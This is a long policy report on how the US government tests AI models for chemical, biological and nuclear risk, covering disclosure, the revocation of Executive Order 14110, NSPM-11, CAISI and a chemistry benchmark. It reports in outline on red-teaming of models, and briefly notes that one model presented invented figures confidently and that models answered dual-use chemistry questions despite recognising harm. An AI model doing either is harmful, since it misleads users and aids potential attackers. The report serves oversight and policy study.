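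Testers have their own reason to keep even harmless questions private. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen a test's answers may score well without having the skill. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes giving the model 1,000 variants of a harmless virus's outer shell and asking how likely each was to assemble correctly. Because the sequences were unpublished, Anthropic was confident that the model had not learned the answers in training. Once testers retire a set of harmless questions, this reason no longer applies and they can publish it.

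None of these reasons clearly applies to the whole of the Department of Energy's plan for tools and testbeds. Parts of it may have been sensitive, but a plan also contains schedules, responsibilities and budgets, which an agency can usually release with the rest blacked out. The simplest explanation is that section 4.1(b) did not require the department to publish it.

### "Transparent, and replicable"

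Keeping this material nonpublic fits awkwardly with the order's definition of a testbed as equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable" testing. The Department of Energy uses the same three adjectives on its testbeds page. It also writes there that its red-teaming results help developers, academics and policymakers understand AI models, and it notes that it has published more than three million research items. But the page contains no red-teaming results, so it is little help to academics without a clearance.

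The Department of Energy did not break the order's rules by keeping tests secret, because the order defines a testbed by what it is equipped to do and does not require every test there to be open. The department can make a secret test replicable, in a limited sense, by having a second cleared team put the same questions to the same model and grade the answers independently. This would catch careless grading, though perhaps not a mistake that all the experts share. The laboratory would have to keep the exact version of the model and a record of every setting, and a company might want its model back before the second test. It is unclear whether NNSA has ever repeated a test in this way.

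The department built most of its testbeds for trials of new processors. The word "transparent" suits those trials but is harder to reconcile with classified work.

### What system cards reveal

Outsiders now learn about some government tests from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's cards are a useful example because Anthropic is the company best known for working with NNSA, though other developers may disclose more or less.

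In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and has had a formal partnership with NNSA for this since February 2024. It does not publish the results, and NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic therefore doesn't have the details to publish, and it has no separate nuclear tests that an outsider could use for comparison.

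The card also mentions biological red-teaming by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI had access to the model for a week and spent at least two or three days red-teaming it. It tested whether Claude could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and propose new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic did not report CAISI's findings, only a summary of all the outside red-teaming, which it said showed "some increase in risk, but not enough to require additional protections".

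Anthropic reported its own trial much more fully. It asked PhD-level experts to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with Claude's help and others with only the internet. Those with Claude scored 1.97 times as high and averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning sign. Readers can see that the score ratio was just below the first threshold, and can disagree with Anthropic about what that means.

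The published details also keep readers from overestimating the improvement between models. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, a third higher than the 0.498 for those using Claude Opus 4 in an earlier trial, but Anthropic disclosed that the later participants had four days instead of two. Comparing each group with its own control group gives ratios of 1.97 and 1.82, a much smaller improvement. The card alone doesn't give enough detail to make this comparison for CAISI's test.

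Anthropic went further in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reporting findings on chemical weapons, the subject on which the Department of Energy has disclosed least. Expert chemists rated Mythos 5's help as at or near specialist level in a few areas, including the selection of agents. They also found arithmetic errors and invented figures that the model presented as confidently as real ones. In a separate biological trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Some of these findings are alarming, but the published summary doesn't include instructions for making a weapon.

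That card's list of chemical and biological evaluations included no government tests. The corresponding list for Claude Opus 5, a month later, also contained only tests by Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic limited the Opus 5 tests to automated ones because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. Its summary of findings for Opus 5 covers chemical and biological weapons and the model's autonomy, but not nuclear weapons.

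The government may still have tested these models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers had often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement included no results. Outsiders had learned more about government testing in late 2024, when the American and British institutes published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

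### The arguments over disclosure

The best argument for secrecy is that a leak can't be undone, while publication adds little if officials can warn the developer privately. Test results show an attacker which model to use and for which step. Redaction is also less reliable than it used to be. In NSM-25, the White House told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider how AI affects their declassification decisions, because AI systems had proved able to extract new insights from redacted data. An official who redacts part of a test report now has to consider what a model could infer from the rest.

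This argument is convincing for questions, answer keys and transcripts. It is weak for basic facts such as which version of a model NNSA tested and when, whether the safeguards were off, whether NNSA recommended changes, and whether the company made them. None of that would help anyone build a weapon. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers with commercial reasons for discretion, accepts much of this for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that testers generally publish which models they examined, their methods in outline, their main findings and the study's limitations.

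Defenders of secrecy can fairly argue that publishing even a headline finding is dangerous when the result is bad, because it alerts people who might misuse the model. The Forum allows for this by letting the amount of disclosure depend on the results. But if testers publish only reassuring results, people will start to read silence as a warning, when it could also mean that nobody ran a test. A better rule would be to publish the same short notice about every tested model after the same delay, whatever the result.

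One reason for disclosure is that experts make mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and two co-authors, 2025) argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts improve the methods. It compares developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly advises evaluators to state what a test is for and to document its metrics, data and procedures.

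Government testers need this scrutiny at least as much as companies do. They depend on companies' goodwill for access to models, which gives them a reason not to embarrass anyone. They also can't stop a release, so publicity is one of the few forms of pressure available.

One serious reply is that publication does not guarantee a real check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. Readers still have to take those results on trust. Even so, the virus trial shows that readers can spot problems in a test's design without rerunning it.

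The other argument for secrecy is that companies could give the government less access if it published results. A company that expects bad publicity can lend its model for two days instead of a month, or not at all. This is a real danger while testing stays voluntary, although it supports compulsory access as much as secrecy. There is also some evidence that companies will tolerate publication. SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risk, published a report on its pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5 independently of the developer, and has since assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Companies might be more nervous about publication by a nuclear weapons agency.

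On balance, the reasons for secrecy justify withholding most of the contents of a test for nuclear risk and the dangerous parts of a test for chemical or biological risk, but not whether a test took place.

### Middle courses

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme for biological tests has three levels of disclosure. The public gets the outline, the main findings and an example question with anything hazardous, such as the name of a virus, removed. Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies can also see detailed methods and fully described threats. Specific weaknesses in a model are shared only with those who need to act on them, such as its developer, until someone has fixed the problem or a set period, perhaps 12 months, has passed. What is known about NNSA's tests of Claude does not meet even the public level, because the findings and limitations are missing. However, the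 Forum wrote its scheme for biology, where no statute prevents disclosure.

NNSA and Anthropic have used a different method, in which NNSA turned secret knowledge into a list of warning signs for the nuclear classifier that people without clearances can use. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, ran the classifier on them, and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that they matched the expected labels. This let NNSA check the safeguard without giving Anthropic any answers about weapon design. The check showed that the classifier worked on artificial prompts, but outsiders still can't judge whether the list covers the right dangers.

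Cleared briefings, such as those in the memorandum between Energy and Commerce, can give an official the actual finding instead of a hint, but the public learns little from them.

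## What the 2025 revocation ended and what it left in place

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with about a line for each, and listed the AI order 59th. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and business regulation, and did not mention AI.

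Three days after revoking the order, Trump set out his own AI policy in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that the advisers found might conflict with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

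This test was loose enough that the advisers could easily have left the checking of AI models for weapons risk alone, since it serves national security. Compulsory reporting by AI companies was a more obvious target. The order did not require the advisers to publish their conclusions. It named only two documents for revision, both budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 three days before he issued Executive Order 14179, in which he told his advisers only to review the actions taken under the earlier order. Some accounts make Executive Order 14179 sound more drastic than that. An entry in the AI policy database of the OECD (2026), a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists among its provisions the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and of "all actions taken under it". The mistake is understandable, because the opening paragraph of Executive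 Order 14179 describes the order as revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", though none of its later clauses does so.

### What revocation does in law

From January 20, 2025, officials no longer had to meet the deadlines in Executive Order 14110, and the White House AI Council no longer had a mandate to follow up on them. But the revocation could not undo reports the President had already received, cancel contracts or close laboratories. It also could not remove powers that Congress had given agencies by statute, and both of the January orders include a standard clause preserving such powers.

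Revoking an order can have a narrow effect. Biden's AI order had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious hacking, so Trump reported the revocation to Congress under the emergency powers laws. In his March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, he wrote that the 2015 emergency remained in effect.

The revocation ended both the Department of Energy's duty under Section 4.1(b) to develop evaluation tools and the section's limit on using those tools for anything other than guarding against threats. Treaties still barred the United States from making chemical and biological weapons, but anyone worried that a government test might turn into weapons research could no longer cite the order's limit.

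The table gives the position of the main pieces of work after the revocation.

| Item | Status | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy's duty to plan and build evaluation tools | Ended | It existed only in the order |
| Energy's testbeds | Continued | They belong to older programmes with their own budgets |
| Energy's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Unknown | Energy created it and could merge or close it without asking Congress |
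| Memorandum of understanding between Energy and Commerce | Not ended by the revocation; later status unknown | It runs to August 2029 unless a department leaves early |
| Homeland Security's report to the President | Completed in 2024 | Revocation cannot undo it |
| The report's recommendations | Unknown for most | They were never binding, so there was nothing to revoke |
| National Academies study | Completed in March 2025 | The contract outlasted the order |
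| Compulsory reporting by AI companies | Instruction ended | Commerce still has the statutory power to ask |
| Agencies' reviews of their data for CBRN risks | Instruction ended | The deadline was two days away |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed in June 2025 | It is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| TRAINS task force | Not ended by the revocation | The institute set it up without an instruction in the order |
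| NSM-25 | Continued until June 5, 2026 | It was a separate presidential document |

Most of the duties that ended outright had needed continuing pressure from the White House. The data reviews, for example, were due on January 22. Agencies that had not finished them could stop, though any that had finished kept their results. It is unclear how many had finished.

Company reporting could end without a formal repeal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had only proposed its quarterly reporting rule and could drop it by doing nothing. Executive Order 14179 told agencies to grant all available exemptions from any rule they meant to withdraw but could not withdraw immediately. Companies needed no exemption from the reporting rule because it was not in force.

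The memorandum between the Departments of Energy and Commerce is harder to classify. It did not depend on the order, but it has no funding of its own, so it could fall out of use without anyone ending it. Its 2029 end date is therefore weak evidence that officials still follow it.

The National Academies committee had finished the public meetings for its study before the revocation and could complete the report without the order. But after January 2025, neither the Defense Department nor the AI Safety Institute had an instruction under the order to act on the report's recommendations.

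### The closure of CWMD

CWMD had written the Homeland Security report, so it was the most obvious body to promote the report's recommendations. The revocation left the office in place because Congress had established it by statute. But in May 2025 the Trump administration proposed abolishing it in the budget request for fiscal year 2026.

The administration needed Congress's permission to dismantle CWMD completely and move its functions elsewhere in the Department of Homeland Security. Since fiscal year 2007, the department's funding laws have barred it from spending money on certain reorganisations unless Congress explicitly authorises them (Painter, 2026, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, Congressional Research Service). The administration asked for an exception, and the House Appropriations Committee endorsed the closure. Congress included the exception in section 513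 of the 2026 funding act, which became law on April 30, 2026.

Much of CWMD's staff had left before Congress agreed to close the office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), it had 223 employees at the end of September 2024 and 200 a year later, when it had funding for 286 positions. By the end of March 2026 it had 137, nearly a third fewer than six months earlier.

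Congress then divided the office's work and money among several parts of the department:

| New home | What it received | 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Training and exercises, programmes for cities, biological support, operational support | $217 million |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk work, the design of detection networks, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57 million |
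| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics and development of detectors | $54 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Large radiation detectors and their support | $40 million |
| Four agencies, including the Coast Guard and Secret Service | Portable detectors | A few million dollars |

These functions do not include AI. CWMD's work on AI had consisted largely of talking to developers and other experts, so it may never have had its own budget line for Congress to transfer. The Office of the Secretary is the most likely place for this work to have gone, because it took over the assessment of CBRN risks, but it is unclear whether anyone there has continued it.

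The functions may soon move again. The administration's 2027 budget request, sent to Congress on April 3 before the 2026 act had passed, would instead put CWMD's strategy, policy, risk and intelligence analysis, along with most of its programmes, into a new office in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This might improve AI testing. CISA joined the TRAINS task force, the government's testing group, for Homeland Security in 2024, so the move would put people who understand chemical and biological threats in the same agency as people who already had a seat in that group. However, CISA has shrunk too, from 3,395 employees in September 2024 to 2,285 in March 2026.

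Homeland Security may also have fewer AI specialists to help. The same request would cut $33 million in funding for staff, including the AI Corps, which the department recruited to help it use the technology.

Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a chemical security blog, wrote that a civil service coordinator would oversee what remained of CWMD, which an assistant secretary had led. He thought some moves made sense, such as giving radiation detectors to the border agency that operates them and training to FEMA, which already does much of the department's training. But he expected the work to have much less influence within the department. He also noted that the statute still described an office under an assistant secretary, and urged Congress to rewrite it.

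Callahan, who led CWMD from 2023 to 2025, opposed the closure in an opinion article for *The Hill*. She argued that states can't prepare on their own for rare disasters such as a radiological or biological attack, and that dismantling the office would make a successful attack more likely while saving little money. The budget figures support her on savings, since the office had $409 million in 2025 and the transferred functions received about $370 million in 2026, roughly a tenth less. Her claim about attacks is harder to judge because most of the detectors and programmes survived under other managers.

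The loss is clearer for AI than for detectors. A radiation monitor at a port works much the same whichever agency owns it. Advice on AI models depends on developers and testers knowing whom to ask, and on that person being senior enough to get answers from several departments. In 2024 Callahan did this herself, and her report went to the President. Neither Painter nor Coyle identifies a successor for that part of her job.

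### NSM-25 after the revocation

Biden called for a national security memorandum in the AI order but issued it separately, as NSM-25. Trump did not include it among the 78 documents he revoked on his first day, so its assignments formally stayed in force. These included NNSA's nuclear tests and the preparation of classified chemical and biological tests.

Trump's Executive Order 14148 gave his national security adviser 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. NSM-25 lasted 15 months beyond that date. It is unclear whether the adviser recommended keeping it or Trump took a long time to replace it.

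In *The National Security Memo on AI*, an analysis written for the Institute for Law & AI in the month of the inauguration, Shaw (2025) thought that most of the testing provisions might survive because they imposed no duties on private companies, unlike the reporting rule in the AI order, and because national security policy tends to change less than other policy under a new President. He also warned that the whole memorandum might be dropped if the new administration favoured deregulation. Both predictions came true, one after the other.

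Shaw also pointed out that a President can stop agencies from carrying out a memorandum by telling their heads to stop, without publishing anything. NSM-25 formally remained in effect, but that does not show that officials followed it during those months.

All the CBRN deadlines in NSM-25 fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while it was still in force. The public evidence that agencies met them is patchy, and it mostly concerns work that had begun earlier:

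- **Testing by Commerce.** The AI Safety Institute had arguably met its target of two models before Trump took office. Its work went on under the new name, including tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, but the institute could do such testing with or without NSM-25.
- **Nuclear testing.** The classifier that NNSA and Anthropic announced in August 2025 shows that they were still working together after the April deadline for first evaluations. Their partnership dates from February 2024, however, and a classifier is not the rapid testing system that NSM-25 called for.
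- **Classified chemical and biological testing.** It is unclear whether the roadmap due in May 2025 or the pilot due two months later exists.
- **Yearly reports to the President.** The first were due in July 2025. If Energy and the institute delivered them, the second set would have been due about a month after Trump rescinded the memorandum.

The chemical and biological roadmap was probably the most vulnerable of these tasks. It required three organisations to agree on something new, and one of them, Homeland Security, was losing the office that knew most about the subject. NNSA, by contrast, had the staff, a willing company and a statutory interest in nuclear secrets, so it had reasons to keep testing AI models even if the White House didn't ask about it.

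### What NSPM-11 put in its place

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This was broader than his revocation of Executive Order 14110, which had left the agencies' own documents in place until someone reviewed them. "Associated guidance" presumably covers the framework for government use of AI that accompanied NSM-25, but it is unclear whether it also covers technical advice that an agency had written for developers.

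The administration's reasons had little to do with weapons tests. In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 is mainly about getting good AI systems to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and making sure the systems work.

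Three of its provisions might look like replacements for the lost CBRN assignments:

| Provision | Who is responsible | Due | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI test range | White House science and budget officials, with Defense, Energy and intelligence officials | Roadmap by September 3, 2026 | Trying out national security uses of AI |
| Joint red-team exercises with willing companies | Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency | Partnerships by October 3, 2026 | Protecting advanced American AI from theft and copying |
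| Standard testing methods | Defense, through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence | October 3, 2026 | Checking AI systems for national security use |

Each is weaker or narrower than it sounds. Trump ordered a roadmap for computing resources and wrote that it should include a test range if money was available. He did not order anyone to build the range by September. The partnerships "may include" the exercises with companies, along with other work such as vetting staff and improving the security of data centres. One threat he had in mind was distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A red team working on that problem would try to copy the model or break into the company, and might never ask the model about a pathogen.

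The testing methods come closest to the earlier work, but they test for different things. White House officials wanted government AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These qualities are worth measuring in a system the army depends on, but they don't show whether a stranger could use a company's chatbot to make a nerve agent. A model that correctly explained a difficult step in weapon design every time would score well for reliability, but the same result would alarm NNSA's testers.

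The public text of NSPM-11 does not assign anyone to test models for chemical, biological or nuclear risk. It mentions Homeland Security only as helping to recruit outside AI experts and draw up a general security strategy, so the department also lost its role advising on classified chemical and biological tests. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security but not the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had been the main point of contact for testing under NSM-25.

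*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two views of the change. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes a move from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to testing inside the national security agencies, with assurance written into contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official, sees more continuity than change in the policies that affect those agencies.

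Horowitz's reading is fair for the military use of AI, his subject, but it does not hold for CBRN testing, because NSM-25 had pages of assignments on it and the public part of its replacement has none. Nguyen is right about the new emphasis, though Biden never sent all testing through the civilian body. The Department of Energy already led the nuclear tests and was to run the classified chemical and biological ones. Contracts also give the government less reach than Nguyen's description might suggest, because they cover the systems it buys, while an attacker would use whatever model was on sale or free to download.

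One clause of NSPM-11 could affect Anthropic, NNSA's best-known partner. It tells agencies that run national security systems to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Observers connected the clause with a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency could stop buying Claude and still test it. It is unclear whether NNSA's partnership with Anthropic is a contract that would need an exception.

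If the classified annex, due by September 3, assigns CBRN tests, Energy is more likely than Commerce to receive them, given the list of addressees. NNSA does not strictly need such an instruction, because statute gives it responsibility for nuclear security and gives Energy its powers over Restricted Data. NNSA had also been testing Claude for months before Biden issued NSM-25. Without NSM-25, however, it has no published duty to finish a test within 30 days of receiving a model or to report the results to the President each year.

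## Who tests models for these risks in late 2026

The federal government still tests AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear risk, although no published order or memorandum from President Trump seems to require it. A small center in the Commerce Department obtains models from companies and tests them for biological and chemical risk. NNSA is responsible for testing them for nuclear risk. Trump's latest instructions on examining models before release concern hacking and went mainly to other agencies.

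| Function | Who does it | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining companies' models | Commerce's center | Voluntary agreements with at least five developers | A company can refuse or set terms |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, through NNSA | Its statutory responsibility for nuclear security and secrets | No published duty to test, and no published results |
| Biological and chemical tests | Commerce's center, with help from other agencies | Instructions from the Secretary of Commerce | About $10 million a year for all the center's work |
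| Hacking tests | The National Security Agency (NSA), Treasury and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency | The order of June 2, 2026 | Companies take part voluntarily |
| Receiving the results | The developer and government officials | The agreements; an informal request from the White House | The center has stopped publishing its reports |
| Acting on a bad result | The developer | Its own policies and promises | No agency has a clear power to stop a release |

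### Commerce's center since June 2025

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI kept much of the institute's job, though Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention nuclear weapons, which the 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments had left to Energy.

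The word "demonstrable" is a reasonable guard against testing for dangers that nobody can define. But read too literally, it would defeat the purpose of examining an unreleased model, which is to find a danger before anyone else demonstrates it. The 2023 order told the Department of Energy to anticipate what models might soon be able to do.

The White House was more explicit about weapons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It warned that the most powerful models might soon help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and recommended that CAISI lead tests of frontier models with agencies that have national security expertise. It also recommended that CAISI work with those agencies and research institutions to build new tests and keep them up to date. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists evaluations, national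 security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. But the plan only recommended these steps, without the deadlines and yearly reports that Biden had required in NSM-25.

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was not among these five large developers, but it has released the weights of many of its models, which testers can download without an agreement.

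According to NIST, the agreements allow the government to test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. This is an improvement on 2024, when Commerce's agreements with companies and NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic were largely separate. In principle, an Energy Department laboratory could now test a Google model with secret questions under an agreement Commerce negotiated.

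The TRAINS task force also still exists, and NIST says its members regularly give feedback on the tests. NIST did not say how long companies must lend their models or what happens after a bad result. It also described the subject only as national security, without mentioning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 40-odd evaluations CAISI had completed by then concerned weapons and how many concerned hacking.

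The center has been unstable since then. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, the government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. That money has to cover work on hacking and AI agents as well as weapons, so the center probably cannot run many trials with human participants, which are slower and more expensive than putting questions to a model.

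It has also stopped publishing its reports on how models perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private companies. For now, the two terms mean the same thing in law. The President's science adviser has until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact.

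### A new chemistry test

The clearest evidence of recent work on chemistry is DualChem, a set of 600 questions released in autumn 2026 by Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. Scale developed it with the center under a partnership announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale asked the government which national security subject to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

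Older tests of dangerous chemistry mostly consisted of openly harmful requests, which a model can easily recognise and refuse. DualChem uses realistic, ambiguous questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

Scale put the questions to about 30 frontier models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. They often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

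The finding about refusals is more useful than the scores because it identifies a fault that developers can fix. A score of 67% on ambiguous chemistry questions does not show how close a model is to helping someone make a nerve agent. Scale also presents DualChem as a measure of "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. A question set gives only indirect evidence of uplift, while a trial with human participants, such as Anthropic's, tests it more directly.

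Scale kept the questions private, so outsiders must rely on its description of how difficult and how relevant they are.

No comparable public account of a government biology test has appeared since CAISI red-teamed Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, though the agreements with developers make continued testing likely.

### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, three days before he replaced NSM-25. It is the closest thing to a current federal scheme for testing new models, but it is about what AI can do to computers and does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

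Trump gave three departments 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency). It works like this:

1. The departments develop secret benchmarks for measuring how good a model is at hacking.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
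3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can repair weaknesses in important computer systems.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could lend its model for two days and stay within the terms.

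The order counts the 30-day review period back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release, although Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the scheme as a 30-day review before public release. Counting from the partner release is better for testers if companies cooperate, because testers see the model sooner and the developer has more time to fix it.

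The order does not name the Department of Energy or assign it a task, though Energy could perhaps join as one of the "other agencies" with which the three departments are to coordinate where appropriate. Commerce appears only because the departments must consult NIST's director, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The omission matters because the definition of a covered frontier model depends entirely on hacking ability. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered, however much it could help someone alter a virus. A specialised biological design tool would almost certainly not be covered either. Large general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so most of those that worry biologists would probably qualify through their hacking ability. But the order lets companies set conditions on how the government uses a model, and a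 company could allow only hacking tests.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework in early August. The White House then kept the text private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Readers of the order therefore know what the framework was meant to contain, but not what companies accepted.

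In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) treats the order and NSPM-11 as signs of a more careful administration. That is fair for hacking, where Trump created a test, a threshold and a responsible official within four months after worries about Anthropic's Mythos model became public. For weapons of mass destruction, the published documents became less cautious, since NSPM-11 removed NSM-25's testing assignments that same week and neither it nor the order replaced them.

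### Energy's testing and its other AI programmes

In *What is Super Intelligence?*, a web page online in November 2026, the Department of Energy still says it is "leading the way by developing adversarial testing" of models, particularly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The page names no programme, laboratory or model and gives no results.

This page is fairly weak evidence of current work. It is undated, and its text reads as if someone had replaced "AI" with "SI" in an older version and missed several places. The department also writes that the work follows unnamed national security memoranda, although Trump had rescinded NSM-25 by then. But officials had updated the page to include Trump administration initiatives, and they kept the claim about testing.

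Other sources do little to confirm the claim. Anthropic's November 2025 system card mentioned its partnership with NNSA, but its June and July 2026 cards leave the state of the nuclear work unclear. Los Alamos appears to have published no results from its study with OpenAI, and there is no public figure for the department's spending on this testing.

NNSA probably still tests models for nuclear risk, because it has the experts and its own interest in protecting nuclear secrets. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department could have disrupted NNSA's best-known partnership, but Klare wrote in September that many federal agencies still used Claude while the dispute was in court. It is much harder to judge how much chemical or biological testing the laboratories do.

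Two larger or more visible AI projects at the Department of Energy are easy to confuse with this work. One is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House science office coordinates the mission, and more than 15 agencies drew up its list of scientific challenges, which range from fusion power to childhood cancer.

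One group of challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* is about protecting the country from emerging threats. It includes detecting biological threats early, assessing nuclear threats and finding countries or groups trying to acquire nuclear weapons. These projects would use AI to counter weapons, but none of the group's nine titles is about testing whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon. Two other challenges are about designing American weapon components faster and finding materials for the nuclear deterrent. The word "solely" in section 4.1(b) had kept that sort of work separate from model testing.

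Genesis could also increase the need for tests. The agencies want AI that can predict how living systems behave, and laboratories that AI can run by itself. Both would be valuable for medicine, but they resemble the biological models and automated laboratories that CWMD worried about in 2024. The published titles do not include a project to test them for misuse, though the department may require safety reviews within each project.

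The other project is Mjölnir, a testbed that the department's energy cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched in April 2026. It is for AI models that help run the electricity system, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), although its description resembles section 4.1(b) because it performs adversarial tests. A utility uploads its model, and the testbed attacks it to see whether it can be made to misbehave or reveal private data. The utility can then compare the model with others.

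Mjölnir tests whether an attacker could harm the model, while NNSA's red-teaming looks for ways the model could help an attacker harm other people. For example, a grid-management model might fail every Mjölnir test and still be of no use to someone trying to build a bomb.

The same announcement mentions $293 million in competitive funding for 26 Genesis challenges, which gives a sense of the department's priorities. The sum is 29 times the yearly budget of Commerce's center.

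### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. Each company promised internal controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to make sure those controls work, and outside auditors. An independent committee would oversee the arrangement.

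The accord's controls are supposed to cover hacking as well as biosecurity and chemical threats, two of the subjects that the June order left out. Nuclear and radiological threats are not among the examples. That may be an oversight, or it may be because an ordinary auditor has no security clearance and could not lawfully see the answers to a serious nuclear test.

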